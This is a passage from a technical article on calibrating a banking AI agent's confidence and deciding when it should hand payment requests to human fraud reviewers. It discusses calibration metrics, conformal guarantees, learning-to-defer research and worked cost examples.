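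Escalating all eight disagreements would have left 37 correct decisions out of 52, or 71.2%. No rule based on disagreement could have caught the other 15 errors, because the agent and the classifier made them together. Shared errors are likely when one system relies on the other's output, as this agent did, but they also occur between separate models. Kaddour and colleagues asked three leading models to predict whether software fixes would succeed. All three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs first, the models agreed in only 44% of cases, but 38% of the shared predictions were right. Agreement between systems that tend to miss the same problems is therefore weak evidence that a case is safe, though disagreement is still a good reason to look more closely.

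### Measuring calibration

Two measures of calibration are common. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests. It states 95% confidence on 80 of them and gets 72 (90%) right. It states 60% confidence on the other 20 and gets 14 (70%) right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of cases with similar confidence, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If the gap is 5 percentage points in a bin with 80% of the cases and 10 points in a bin with the other 20%, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

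The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A correct answer at 95% confidence has a squared difference of 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one has 0.95² = 0.9025. The average over all 100 requests is 0.118. Lower is better for both measures.

ECE and the Brier score can rank agents differently. An agent that stated 86% confidence for every request, matching its overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero, but like Agent B in the earlier example, it couldn't choose which cases to hand off. Its Brier score would be 0.120, slightly worse than the first agent's, because the Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration.

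ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Some of the questions had answers that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

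### Recalibration

If a model's confidence is systematically wrong, the bank can correct it afterwards using labelled cases held out of training. Temperature scaling does this with one number, *T*. It converts a probability *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides by *T* and converts the result back into a probability. The bank picks the value of *T* that makes the observed outcomes most probable. A temperature of about 2.6 turns 90% into 70%. It also turns 98% into 82%, which is roughly the correction that GPT-5.6-sol needed on the search questions. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, which helps when the estimates are all too high or all too low, as Sharma's were.

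Isotonic regression is more flexible. It assumes only that true risk never falls as stated risk rises. Suppose three equally large groups of requests have stated risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and observed fraud rates of 0.8%, 0.6% and 3%. The first two rates are out of order, so the method merges them at 0.7%. The agent then treats a stated risk of 0.5% or 1% as 0.7%, and a stated risk of 2% as 3%. When the data include few frauds, these corrections can reflect chance.

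Neither method can make a signal more informative, because neither reorders the cases by risk. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's self-reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC of those reviews was only 0.58. Recalibrating a signal this weak moves most estimates close to the average success rate, so a bank that did this would end up with something similar to Agent B.

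### Good averages and a bad tail

An agent can have a low ECE and still lose a lot of money by escalating too few requests. For example, suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them from thieves. For 9,800 of the requests, it correctly estimates the risk at 0.6%. For the other 200, which combine a new email address with a new payee, it estimates the risk at 0.5%, but the true risk is 20%. The ECE is only 0.004 because those 200 requests are 2% of the total. But every estimate is below the 1.1% threshold, so the agent acts on all the requests, and 40 thieves among the 200 take $80,000. Sending those 200 requests to reviewers would have cost about $11,500, including the frauds that reviewers miss.

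The usual way of calculating ECE makes this hard to see. With ten bins of equal width, every estimate from 0% to 10% falls into the same bin, so an agent that separates 0.5% from 2% can get the same score as one that doesn't. A bank should use narrow bins around its threshold and check them separately for each kind of request, but this takes many requests when the event is rare. A thousand requests with a true risk of 1% will contain about ten frauds, and the measured rate could fall anywhere between roughly 0.5% and 1.8% by chance alone.

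Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in real agent runs. Their agent answered 300 questions by searching an encyclopaedia and estimated its chance of success at each step. Isotonic regression cut the overall ECE from 0.125 to 0.028. But when the researchers grouped the estimates by step number, the worst group still had an error of 0.26, down only slightly from 0.29 before the correction. An agent that is calibrated across a day's conversations may still be badly overconfident when it has to decide about a payment.

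### Choosing a threshold on past cases

In selective prediction, a model decides only the cases on which it is confident enough. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides, and its risk is the error rate among them. To set the confidence threshold, a bank can sort past cases with known outcomes by the agent's score, calculate the coverage and risk at each possible threshold, and plot them as a risk-coverage curve. The scores do not need to be calibrated probabilities, because only their order matters.

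Agents A and B both have a risk of 1% at full coverage. At 95% coverage, Agent A's risk falls to 0.21% (20 frauds in 9,500 requests), while Agent B's is still 1%, so B's risk-coverage curve is flat.

Zhang and colleagues explain why such comparisons have to hold coverage fixed. One model might answer 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another 80% with 90% accuracy, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) avoids the need to pick one coverage level by averaging the risk over all of them, and a smaller area is better. However, that average includes levels at which the agent would escalate half of all customers, and the range between perhaps 90% and 100% coverage matters much more to a bank.

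Reading the threshold straight off the curve is too optimistic, because the past cases may, by chance, have included less fraud than future ones will. A selective guarantee allows for this by keeping the fraud rate among automated requests below a target with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. Agent A's rate on the past cases is 0.21%, but the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.31%, so the bank could promise a rate below 0.35% at this threshold but not below 0.25%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best increases the chance that one passes by luck. One remedy is to start with the most cautious threshold, relax it step by step, and stop at the first that fails.

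Conformal risk control gives a related guarantee with simple arithmetic. The bank counts *k*, the frauds that the agent would have let through among *n* past requests, and accepts a threshold if (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the target. With 10,000 past requests and a target of 0.25%, *k* can be at most 24, so Agent A passes. The guarantee covers frauds as a share of *all* requests, including escalated ones, and holds only on average over many repetitions of the exercise, so a bank with an unlucky set of past cases could exceed the target. The method can also limit the average amount lost, as long as the loss on any one request has a maximum.

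An older related method, conformal prediction, gives each request a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 99%. An agent could escalate whenever the set contains both "genuine" and "fraud". But if only 1% of requests are fraudulent, an agent that always answers "genuine" meets the 99% guarantee without catching any fraud. The bank has to require the 99% rate separately for fraudulent requests, which again takes many past examples of fraud.

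### When fraud changes

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that past and future cases are alike enough that their order carries no information. Fraud regularly breaks this assumption.

The first is a change in the number of thieves. If their number triples but they behave as before, Agent A will let through about 60 instead of 20, and the fraud rate among its automated requests will rise to about 0.6%, twice the upper limit the bank had calculated. A request that used to carry a 0.5% risk will carry about 1.5% and should go to a reviewer. The requests are still ranked correctly by risk, so the bank can correct the estimates by multiplying the odds by three.

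A change in thieves' tactics does more damage. If thieves start to control victims' phones remotely, a familiar device no longer suggests an honest customer, and the classifier will give some of the most dangerous requests the lowest scores. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because the classifier is ranking requests in the wrong order. The bank needs examples of the new fraud, which arrive late because victims may take weeks to notice and report a theft.

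Many published results don't test for this. Sharma, for example, split the transactions into training and test sets at random instead of by date, so the classifier learned from frauds from the same period as those in the test set. Lin and colleagues describe methods that give more weight to past cases resembling current ones, or that adjust the target as errors come in. They also note that an agent itself weakens the assumption, because its actions affect what happens later in the same conversation. A bank can at least set its threshold on one month's cases and check it on the next month's before relying on it.

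### Which doubts a question, more evidence or a reviewer can settle

To choose the right response, the agent needs to know why it is unsure, even if its estimate of a 3% chance of error is perfectly calibrated.

| Source of doubt | Example | Ask the customer | Get more evidence | Send to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Two saved payees called Mike | Settles it | May help, if past payments favour one | Reviewer has to ask the same question |
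| Missing knowledge of the rules | Agent is unsure whether a limit applies | Rarely helps | Looking up the policy settles it | Helps if the reviewer knows the policy |
| Missing knowledge of the facts | Customer may be a thief | A thief can answer too | Device records or a call to the old number may settle it | Helps if the reviewer can get evidence that the agent can't |
| Disagreement among experts | Trained reviewers differ on the same file | Doesn't help | Helps only if they lack a fact | Produces a decision, but another reviewer might decide differently |

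The common signals mix these doubts together. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods of estimating confidence on five models, using 539 questions written in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with too little context to answer. A method scored 1 if it withheld exactly the worst answers first and 0 if it withheld answers at random. Confidence that the model stated in a separate step scored 0.61 when the only problem was missing knowledge, 0.42 when the researchers mixed in the unclear questions, and 0.26 on the questions with several acceptable answers. All 16 methods did worse in both of the latter conditions.

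*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) added a separate classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous, which improved error prediction across the models and datasets it tested. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring ambiguity over the possible readings of a request instead of the possible answers. An agent could list the readings of "pay Mike" and compare how likely each one is. It would still need to know whether the readings lead to different actions.

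Disagreement among experts is the hardest kind of uncertainty for an escalation policy to handle, because it can produce the same estimate as the agent's own ignorance. If half of a bank's reviewers would release a payment and half would block it, an agent trained on their decisions should estimate a 50% chance of release, and more training data of the same kind won't change that. If the agent escalates the case, the decision depends on which reviewer is free. The bank can find such cases by having two reviewers decide the same file independently. If they often disagree, clarifying the policy will help more than improving the agent's estimates.

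## Comparing the agent with the reviewer

An agent that escalates whenever it is unsure relies on the reviewer to do better, and sometimes the reviewer does worse. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that screens patients for skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these melanomas, handing them over adds errors.

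A bank faces the same problem when a criminal has coached an account owner through a scam. The agent may have good grounds for doubt, but a reviewer who phones the owner will hear the same rehearsed story. Conversely, an agent may be fairly confident about a request that a reviewer could settle almost for certain with one call.

The threshold formula derived earlier uses a single figure for the share of frauds that reviewers miss. Suppose they miss 10% of ordinary account takeovers but 90% of coached scams. For a $2,000 payment with a 5% risk of fraud, acting costs $100 on average. Escalating costs $29.40 if the suspected fraud is a takeover and $109.40 if it is a coached scam. The agent is equally unsure about both payments, but only the suspected takeover is worth a review. The threshold for escalating is 1.1% for takeovers and 9.4% for coached scams. When the risk of a coached scam is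 below 9.4%, the bank needs some other defence, such as holding the payment overnight.

### The rule, and four cases

Learning to defer means training a system to send each case to whichever of model and human is likelier to decide it well. Researchers in this field call escalation "deferral" and the reviewer "the expert". For a case *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the agent's best answer is right and *b*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer's answer is right. The objective is to minimise the errors of the whole system, which are the sum of:

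- 1 − *a*(*x*) over the cases that the agent decides
- 1 − *b*(*x*) over the cases that it defers

Mozannar and Sontag prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that the best rule is to defer when *b*(*x*) is at least as large as *a*(*x*). The rule can also include a fixed penalty for each review on the reviewer's side. When some errors are worse than others, the same comparison becomes the cost calculation above.

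In the following invented example, a bank has time to review two of four requests. One policy escalates the two requests the agent is least confident about, and the other follows the learning-to-defer rule.

| Request | Agent right | Reviewer right | Lowest confidence | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by an owner whom a scammer may have coached | 60% | 50% | Escalate | Act |
| Payment to a new supplier, whom the reviewer can phone | 70% | 95% | Escalate | Escalate |
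| Payment from a new phone abroad, where the reviewer can check travel records | 88% | 98% | Act | Escalate |
| Transfer between the customer's own accounts | 99% | 97% | Act | Act |

If the agent decided all four, it would make 0.83 errors on average. Escalating by confidence reduces this to 0.68, and learning to defer reduces it to 0.48 with the same number of reviews. The difference comes from moving one review from the coached owner, where it does harm, to the customer abroad, where the agent was already fairly confident.

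Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to the fixed-cost rejection of Chow's rule if the human's expected loss is the same on every case. A bank therefore gains from modelling its reviewers only to the extent that their accuracy varies predictably from case to case.

### Teaching a system the rule

The rule depends on two probabilities, which a bank has to estimate from past cases that include both the correct answer and the human's decision. Madras and colleagues trained one neural network to answer and another to output the probability of deferring. The second network learned to predict whose answer would have the lower loss. They tested the method on partly synthetic data, with simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent.

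Training can't minimise the number of errors directly. A neural network learns through small parameter changes that reduce its loss, but a small change usually leaves the number of errors the same, so the error count can't be used to work out which changes would help. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the error count. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also produces the best possible decisions. If a surrogate is inconsistent, training can reach the lowest possible surrogate loss and still produce the wrong policy.

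In practice, training only gets close to the minimum of the surrogate loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) explains that a consistency bound limits how far the decisions can then be from the best ones, given how far the surrogate loss is from its minimum. Plain consistency is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the best rule.

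Mozannar and Sontag showed that an extension of the Madras loss to more than two answers is not consistent. In one of their image-recognition experiments, a system trained with it learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's loss stayed constant.

Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The system divides a total probability of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer", and its loss on each training case is:

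−log p(correct answer) − [human was right] × log p(defer)

The bracket equals 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the system for giving probability to the correct answer. The second rewards it for giving probability to "defer", but only when the human was right.

At the surrogate's minimum, each answer's share is its true probability divided by 1 + *b*(*x*), and the share for "defer" is *b*(*x*) divided by the same number. Suppose the agent's best answer for the payment to a new supplier is "genuine", with a probability of 70%. The shares are then 0.36 for "genuine", 0.15 for "fraud" and 0.49 for "defer". The system picks the largest share and defers. Dividing everything by the same number doesn't change the order, so the surrogate leads to the correct rule.

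A bank also needs the reviewer's actual chance of being right, because it multiplies that chance by sums of money. In principle, it can calculate this chance by dividing the share for "defer" by the remaining share, so 0.49 divided by 0.51 gives about 0.95. But *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) points out that nothing in training keeps the share for "defer" below one half. A share of 0.6 would imply a 150% chance that the reviewer is right. In the paper's test on pictures of ten kinds of object, with a simulated human who was good at only five of them, 39.4% of the estimates were above 100%.

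Their fix replaces the shared total with separate yes-or-no questions. The system separately estimates the probability of each answer and the probability that the human will be right, and each estimate must lie between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error for its estimates of the human's accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the older method after the researchers capped that method's impossible values at 100%. The system's decisions were about as accurate as before, and more accurate on some tasks.

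### Training the agent and the deferral rule together or apart

All three methods can train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag argue for this because a model with limited capacity should not use it on cases the human will decide anyway. In their simplest experiment, the data contained two groups, the human was good at one of them, and the model could only draw a straight boundary. A model trained on both groups fitted neither well. When they trained the model without the answers to cases the human got right, the whole system was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one that trained two separate models and compared their confidence.

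Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was right 70% of the time and the separately trained one 62%. In another test, the researchers simulated a typical human by sampling from the labels that crowd workers had given each picture. Their best method reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for separate training, but it deferred 48% of the pictures to the human, compared with about 21% for the separate method. At those rates, a bank would pay for more than twice as many reviews to gain 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

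The specialisation that produces these gains also makes the system fragile. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, consider a company that screens online purchases for fraud. A jointly trained classifier has learned to neglect the purchases that are likely to go to analysts. If the analysts are suddenly unavailable, the classifier has to decide those purchases too. The analysts also lose a source of advice, because the classifier's score means little on the cases they see.

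Leitão and colleagues recommend training the classifier first, on all cases, and then learning who should handle each case. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) calls this two-stage learning to defer, in which the predictor stays fixed and only the deferral function is learned. Separate training can still keep the theoretical guarantee, since later researchers found consistent loss functions for it.

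For a customer-service agent, separate training is usually more practical. Companies often rent the underlying language model, and retraining it around the weaknesses of one review team would be expensive. The bank can instead leave the language model unchanged, take the risk estimate from a fraud classifier, and build a small separate model of its reviewers. Mozannar and Sontag's argument for joint training is also weaker here, because it is strongest when the model is small or data are scarce. It still applies to the fraud classifier if the bank has only a few hundred known fraud cases.

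### Several reviewers, and language models

With a team of reviewers, the system has to choose a person as well as decide whether to escalate. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which adds a "defer" option for each reviewer, gives too much weight to cases that many reviewers decide correctly. If six of eight reviewers are correct, the loss includes one term for the correct answer and one for each of the six, so the case has seven times its normal weight in training. These are mostly easy cases, on which it hardly matters who decides.

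One later fix rewards only the highest-scoring reviewer among those who were right, so training lowers the scores of the others who were right. In a synthetic test with a specialist in rare cases, a system trained this way never chose the specialist for cases that other reviewers could also decide. Montreuil and colleagues' method chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. It estimates the probabilities of the answers in one part of the model and gives each reviewer an independent yes-or-no estimate, so adding a reviewer does not affect the rest.

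The same paper includes a test using crowd workers' labels for small photographs of everyday things. The new method was the most accurate with 5, 10 and 20 annotators, while one older method fell from 89% accuracy to 47% as the number of annotators grew. But the benefit over using no humans can be small. In a related test with simulated experts, the new method was right on about 92% of pictures, compared with about 91% for a classifier alone.

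Other recent work addresses narrower problems:

- *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) derives losses with a guarantee suited to limited models. If some model of the chosen type, together with the experts, could decide every case correctly, minimising the loss will find such a solution. Few fraud problems are that clean.
- *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* deals with teams in which a few experts are the best choice for most cases, which leaves the system with little practice in choosing the others.
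- Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, feed each expert's recent results into the deferral model, so that it can respond when someone's accuracy changes, for instance through fatigue. Their system adapted better than earlier methods on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies deferral to language models. Its system starts without knowing how reliable the model's confidence is, and learns the correct answer only for questions it sends to an expert. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a simple learner can stop sending such answers for review and so never get the evidence it needs to correct its estimate. The paper's system avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. It therefore escalates more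 at first and less as evidence accumulates.

The method was tested on mathematics and medical exam questions, with small Qwen models answering each question 20 times. On the medical questions, even when all 20 of the larger model's answers agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the new method.

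The method also makes escalation harder as the queue grows. Because it assumes that experts are always right, it learns when the model is unreliable but not whether a fallible reviewer would do better. A bank would have to add that comparison, and its reviewers' decisions would be less reliable training labels than the exam answers were.

### DeCCaF and limits on each analyst's time

A rule that sends each case to the best person can overload one person with every case. Alves and colleagues built the deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework (DeCCaF) for fraud teams in which each analyst can handle a limited number of cases. They train or run its three parts separately.

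The first part is an ordinary fraud classifier. The researchers weight each training case by the cost of misclassifying it, so that at a score of 0.5, accepting and rejecting an application cost the same. Like those from Sharma's weighted classifier, these scores are not real-world frequencies.

The second part is a model of human expertise. It takes the details of a case and the identity of an analyst, and estimates the probability that the analyst will decide the case correctly. Because DeCCaF uses a single model for the whole team, it needs only one analyst's opinion per training case, whereas many earlier methods needed every analyst's. What the model learns about one analyst's mistakes can improve its estimates for another, and the identity input lets it learn how analysts differ.

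The third part assigns a batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, together. The bank states how many cases each analyst can take. A constraint solver, a program that searches for the best combination allowed by a set of rules, then gives each case to one analyst or to the classifier to maximise the expected number of correct decisions.

Assigning cases as a batch can produce more correct decisions than assigning them in order. In an invented example, Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana has a 95% chance of deciding case 1 correctly and a 94% chance on case 2, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. A system that handles cases in order gives case 1 to Ana, the better analyst for it, and leaves case 2 to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them raises that to 1.84. Finding the best assignment for a large batch can take a very long time, so the researchers stopped the solver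 after a fixed period. On their machine, allowing more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

A customer in a live chat can't always wait for a batch to fill. A bank could still use this method for payments on hold, but in a chat it would have to assign each case immediately and keep some of the best reviewers' time free for harder cases that may arrive later.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million synthetic bank account applications. The applications imitate real ones, and 1.1% are fraudulent. A separate alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF decided who should review each alert. For each of the nine simulated analysts, a formula set the chance of error based on the application's details and the alert model's score, and a random draw determined whether the analyst made a mistake. To create a history for training, the researchers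 randomly assigned past alerts to the analysts, which gave about 2,900 decisions per analyst.

They repeated the test in six scenarios, combining two alert rates (the share of honest applications that the alert model flagged) with three weights for wrongly rejecting an honest applicant. Each scenario had its own team of nine, with 25 variations in training data and analysts' capacity. The table shows the average weighted total of errors per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongful rejection as 0.057, which is the middle weight and the one used earlier.

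| How the alerts were decided | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| One-vs-all method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF cut misclassification cost by an average of 8.4% across the six scenarios. They don't say what they compared it with, but in the published averages its cost was about 9% lower than that of the one-vs-all method adapted for teams, about 13% lower than that of random assignment, and about 25% lower than that of the classifier alone.

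These costs exclude the analysts' pay. At the running case's prices of $2,000 for a missed fraud and $8 for a review, 90 reviews per 100 alerts would cost $720. With the lower alert rate, DeCCaF would reduce the cost of errors by about $2,360 compared with the classifier alone, which leaves a saving of about $1,640 after paying for the reviews. Random assignment would reduce the cost of errors by about $1,160, which leaves about $440.

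DeCCaF did no better than random assignment at the lower alert rate with the lowest penalty for wrongful rejections. With that penalty, at either alert rate, the model of expertise was worse than a coin toss at ranking how likely the analysts were to be right.

The experiment also can't show how often an agent should escalate. To test whether the system could model every analyst, the researchers made it divide the alerts about equally among the nine analysts and the classifier. Humans therefore decided about 90% of alerts regardless of the system's estimates. The 8.4% measures the value of sending the right alerts to the right people when the number of reviews is fixed.

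### When modelling the reviewers doesn't help

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had the opposite result. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of bank applications to build a public dataset with decisions from 50 synthetic analysts. Some analysts consider many details of an application and some only a few. Others rely heavily on the fraud model's score or wrongly reject older applicants more often. The dataset also includes capacity rules, with batches of 250 or 5,000 cases, human review of up to 20% or 50% of each batch, and either no absences or half the team away. Combining these settings produced 300 test scenarios.

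The researchers compared a simple policy with two that predicted each analyst's errors. The simple policy rejected the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next highest to analysts at random until their time ran out, and accepted the rest. When the team included all four types of analyst, the simple policy beat both of the others in every setting shown, by roughly 1% to 5%. All three did much better than the fraud model alone. Predicting errors helped only when the team consisted entirely of analysts with simpler habits, such as following the model's score. In those teams, the better of the two error-predicting policies lowered the cost by up to 5%.

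The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds. In the DeCCaF test's middle scenario with the lower alert rate, an analyst's 2,900 decisions included about 330 frauds, and the analyst missed about 55 of them. If 50 analysts had split all of that scenario's alerts, each would have had only about 10 misses for a model to learn from.

A bank may have even less data. Agent A in the earlier example escalated 80 thieves among 10,000 requests, and reviewers who miss 10% would let 8 of them through. Eight mistakes are too few to show which kinds of fraud each reviewer tends to miss. The bank could start with one estimate for the whole team and a few broad kinds of case, such as takeovers and coached scams, and model individual reviewers only once it has recorded enough mistakes.

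Synthetic analysts make these experiments possible, but they limit what a bank can conclude from the results. The analysts' errors follow a formula that a model can in principle recover, whereas real reviewers consult colleagues, learn from recent fraud cases and perform worse on some days than others. The experiments therefore test whether an assignment method can exploit patterns in human error, but they don't measure how strong those patterns are in a real fraud team.

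Data from real experts are scarce. In 2023, Alves and colleagues knew of only two public datasets suitable for training a system to choose among several experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with readings from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets that 170 crowd workers labelled for hate speech, averaging 87 tweets each. In both datasets, as in the photograph-labelling test by Montreuil and colleagues, people recorded their answers in advance and no criminal was trying to deceive them. A live trial would also have to measure how reviewers behave once the system changes the mix of cases they receive.

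### Records, absences and new staff

A bank that already escalates its doubtful cases has a biased record of its reviewers' abilities. Leitão and colleagues give the example of fraud analysts who see only the hardest 5% or so of purchases. Their decisions on those purchases are little evidence of how they would do on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag suggest predicting the missing human decisions, but that works only if the reviewed cases resemble the others. Some outcomes may be missing too, because a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was genuine.

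Random assignment gives better evidence. The researchers trained DeCCaF on alerts they had distributed at random, and a bank could do the same with a small share of its escalations. Alves and colleagues also recommend this for the analysts' sake. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager who compares raw error rates may conclude that the analyst has become worse. Occasional random cases allow a comparison on equal terms. To learn about cases that the agent normally decides, the bank would have to send reviewers a few of those too, which would take time and delay those decisions.

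A new reviewer has no record, and an experienced reviewer's record may go out of date after training or a new policy. Madras and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many decision-makers could work for someone new, because people tend to make similar mistakes. If so, a bank can start by assuming that a newcomer performs like the team average, then adjust that estimate as decisions accumulate. For established staff, the bank can update the estimate from recent results, as Mou and Wynn do, provided it learns quickly whether the reviewers' decisions were right. But reports of fraud arrive late, so the most recent part of a reviewer's record may be the least complete.

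Absences are easier to handle if the bank has trained the parts separately. DeCCaF takes each analyst's capacity as an input when it assigns a batch, so the bank can set an absent analyst's capacity to zero without retraining. The classifier has learned from all the alerts and can take over some of that analyst's share. A jointly trained classifier may be a poor substitute. In one image test by Montreuil and colleagues, a classifier trained alone was right 91% of the time. Under one of the older joint losses, the classifier's own accuracy was 83% with eight simulated experts and 68% with 32. That loss let errors in modelling the experts interfere with the classifier. Deliberate specialisation is a different fault, but either one would leave the bank with a weak classifier if all its reviewers were away.

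Comparing the agent with the reviewer can also produce unfair results even when the reviewer is fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on tweets, with a simulated human who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on others. The rate at which harmless tweets were flagged as offensive differed between the two groups by 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the human. When a system gave each tweet to whichever of them it rated as more confident, the gap grew to 0.45. Their own method did not reduce it significantly. A bank therefore has to measure wrongful refusals and delays for each group across the combined system, because separate audits of the agent and the reviewers can miss a disparity caused by how cases are divided between them.

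## Choosing the moment in a conversation to hand over

The comparison between agent and reviewer so far assumes one decision per request. In a chat, the agent decides again after every message, and what it knows changes in between. An agent that hands over at the first doubt sends reviewers cases it could have settled by asking one more question, but if it waits too long, the reviewer takes over a conversation that has already gone badly.

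*Time to Transfer* (2020) defined this task for chatbots in online shops as following the conversation, predicting when the chatbot will fail, and transferring the customer in time. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which a decision-maker at each step either stops or accepts a penalty to see one more piece of evidence. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) applied optimal stopping to sales, using a language model that follows a live conversation and decides when the salesperson should give up on a prospect.

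### A threshold that changes over time

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies optimal stopping to escalation. In its setup, a small language model hands over to a larger model, not to a person, partway through writing an answer. The small model keeps a running estimate, *B*, of the chance that its finished answer will be right. The larger model is right with probability *s*, and *n* steps of writing remain. There is a penalty of *g* for calling the larger model, *k* for each further step, and *L* for a wrong answer.

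- Handing over now costs *g* + (1 − *s*)*L*.
- Finishing alone costs *nk* + (1 − *B*)*L*.

Handing over is therefore cheaper when:

B < s − g/L + nk/L

The last term shrinks as the answer nears its end, so an agent following this rule hands over most readily at the start. This is often a mistake, because the rule leaves out the option of continuing for one more step and then deciding. The next piece of evidence might resolve the doubt with much less effort than an escalation would take.

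Shaikh finds the best rule by working backwards from the last step, where the model can only answer or hand over, so the loss from each choice is known. One step earlier, the model compares the loss from handing over with the loss from taking one more step plus the average loss from whatever it would do next. Repeating this back to the start gives a threshold for every step.

In a 40-step simulation, the simple rule started with a threshold of 83%. Every question began with a 60% chance of success, so the rule handed over 62% of them at the first step. The rule calculated backwards from the last step had a threshold of only 2% at the start and 8% near the end. The threshold then jumped to 75% at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive. This rule handed over 40% of questions and got 96.0% right, while the simple rule handed over 68% and got 93.4% right.

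However, the thresholds don't have to rise over time. When Shaikh made the penalty for each step ten times as large, the best threshold stayed near 100% for the first half, fell to about 20% and then rose to about 30%. Whether an agent should become more or less willing to escalate during a chat depends on the penalty for another turn and how much that turn is likely to reveal.

Shaikh's test on real models was narrower. A small programming model could hand any of 257 tasks to a larger one, using a fixed threshold. The small model solved 62% of the tasks on its own. With handovers partway through, the pair solved about 75% while generating roughly as much text as the small model alone. Letting the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over gave the same accuracy but took over 40% more text. However, the small model's estimates were barely better than chance at the start of an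 answer (an AUROC of 0.51, against 0.76 at the end), so early handovers rested on weak evidence. The test didn't try a changing threshold or involve customers waiting for a result.

More evidence helps only if it isn't misleading. In another simulation, Shaikh disguised up to 30% of the failing cases as successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases handed over fell from 47% to 37%. A thief with a well-prepared story could have the same effect on a bank's agent, which would grow more confident with every answer the thief gave.

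### Three turns of the running case

For the bank, the agent can track the risk of fraud instead of its own chance of success. At the earlier prices, acting on a request with fraud risk *q* costs $2,000*q* and escalating it costs $20 + $188*q*, so escalating is cheaper once *q* exceeds about 1.1%. An identity check costs $1. Suppose 60% of thieves fail the check, as before, but 5% of honest customers now fail it too, because they mistype the code or have lost their phone.

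In turn 1, the customer asks to change the email address, and the agent puts the risk of fraud at 0.5%. Escalating would cost about $21 and acting about $10, so the agent continues. It prepares the change but doesn't save it yet, because saving it could lock out the real owner. The agent can continue with some doubt at little risk as long as nothing irreversible has happened.

**Turn 2.** The customer asks to send $2,000 to a new payee. If thieves are four times as likely as honest customers to make this request next, the odds of fraud quadruple and the risk rises to about 2%. Acting would now cost $40, and escalating would cost $23.76. An agent that compared only those two options would escalate.

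**Turn 3.** The agent asks for a one-time code instead, and its next move depends on the result:

| Result of the check | Share of customers | Risk of fraud afterwards | Cheapest choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 93.9% | 0.85% | Act | $17.04 |
| Fail | 6.1% | 20% | Escalate | $56.98 |

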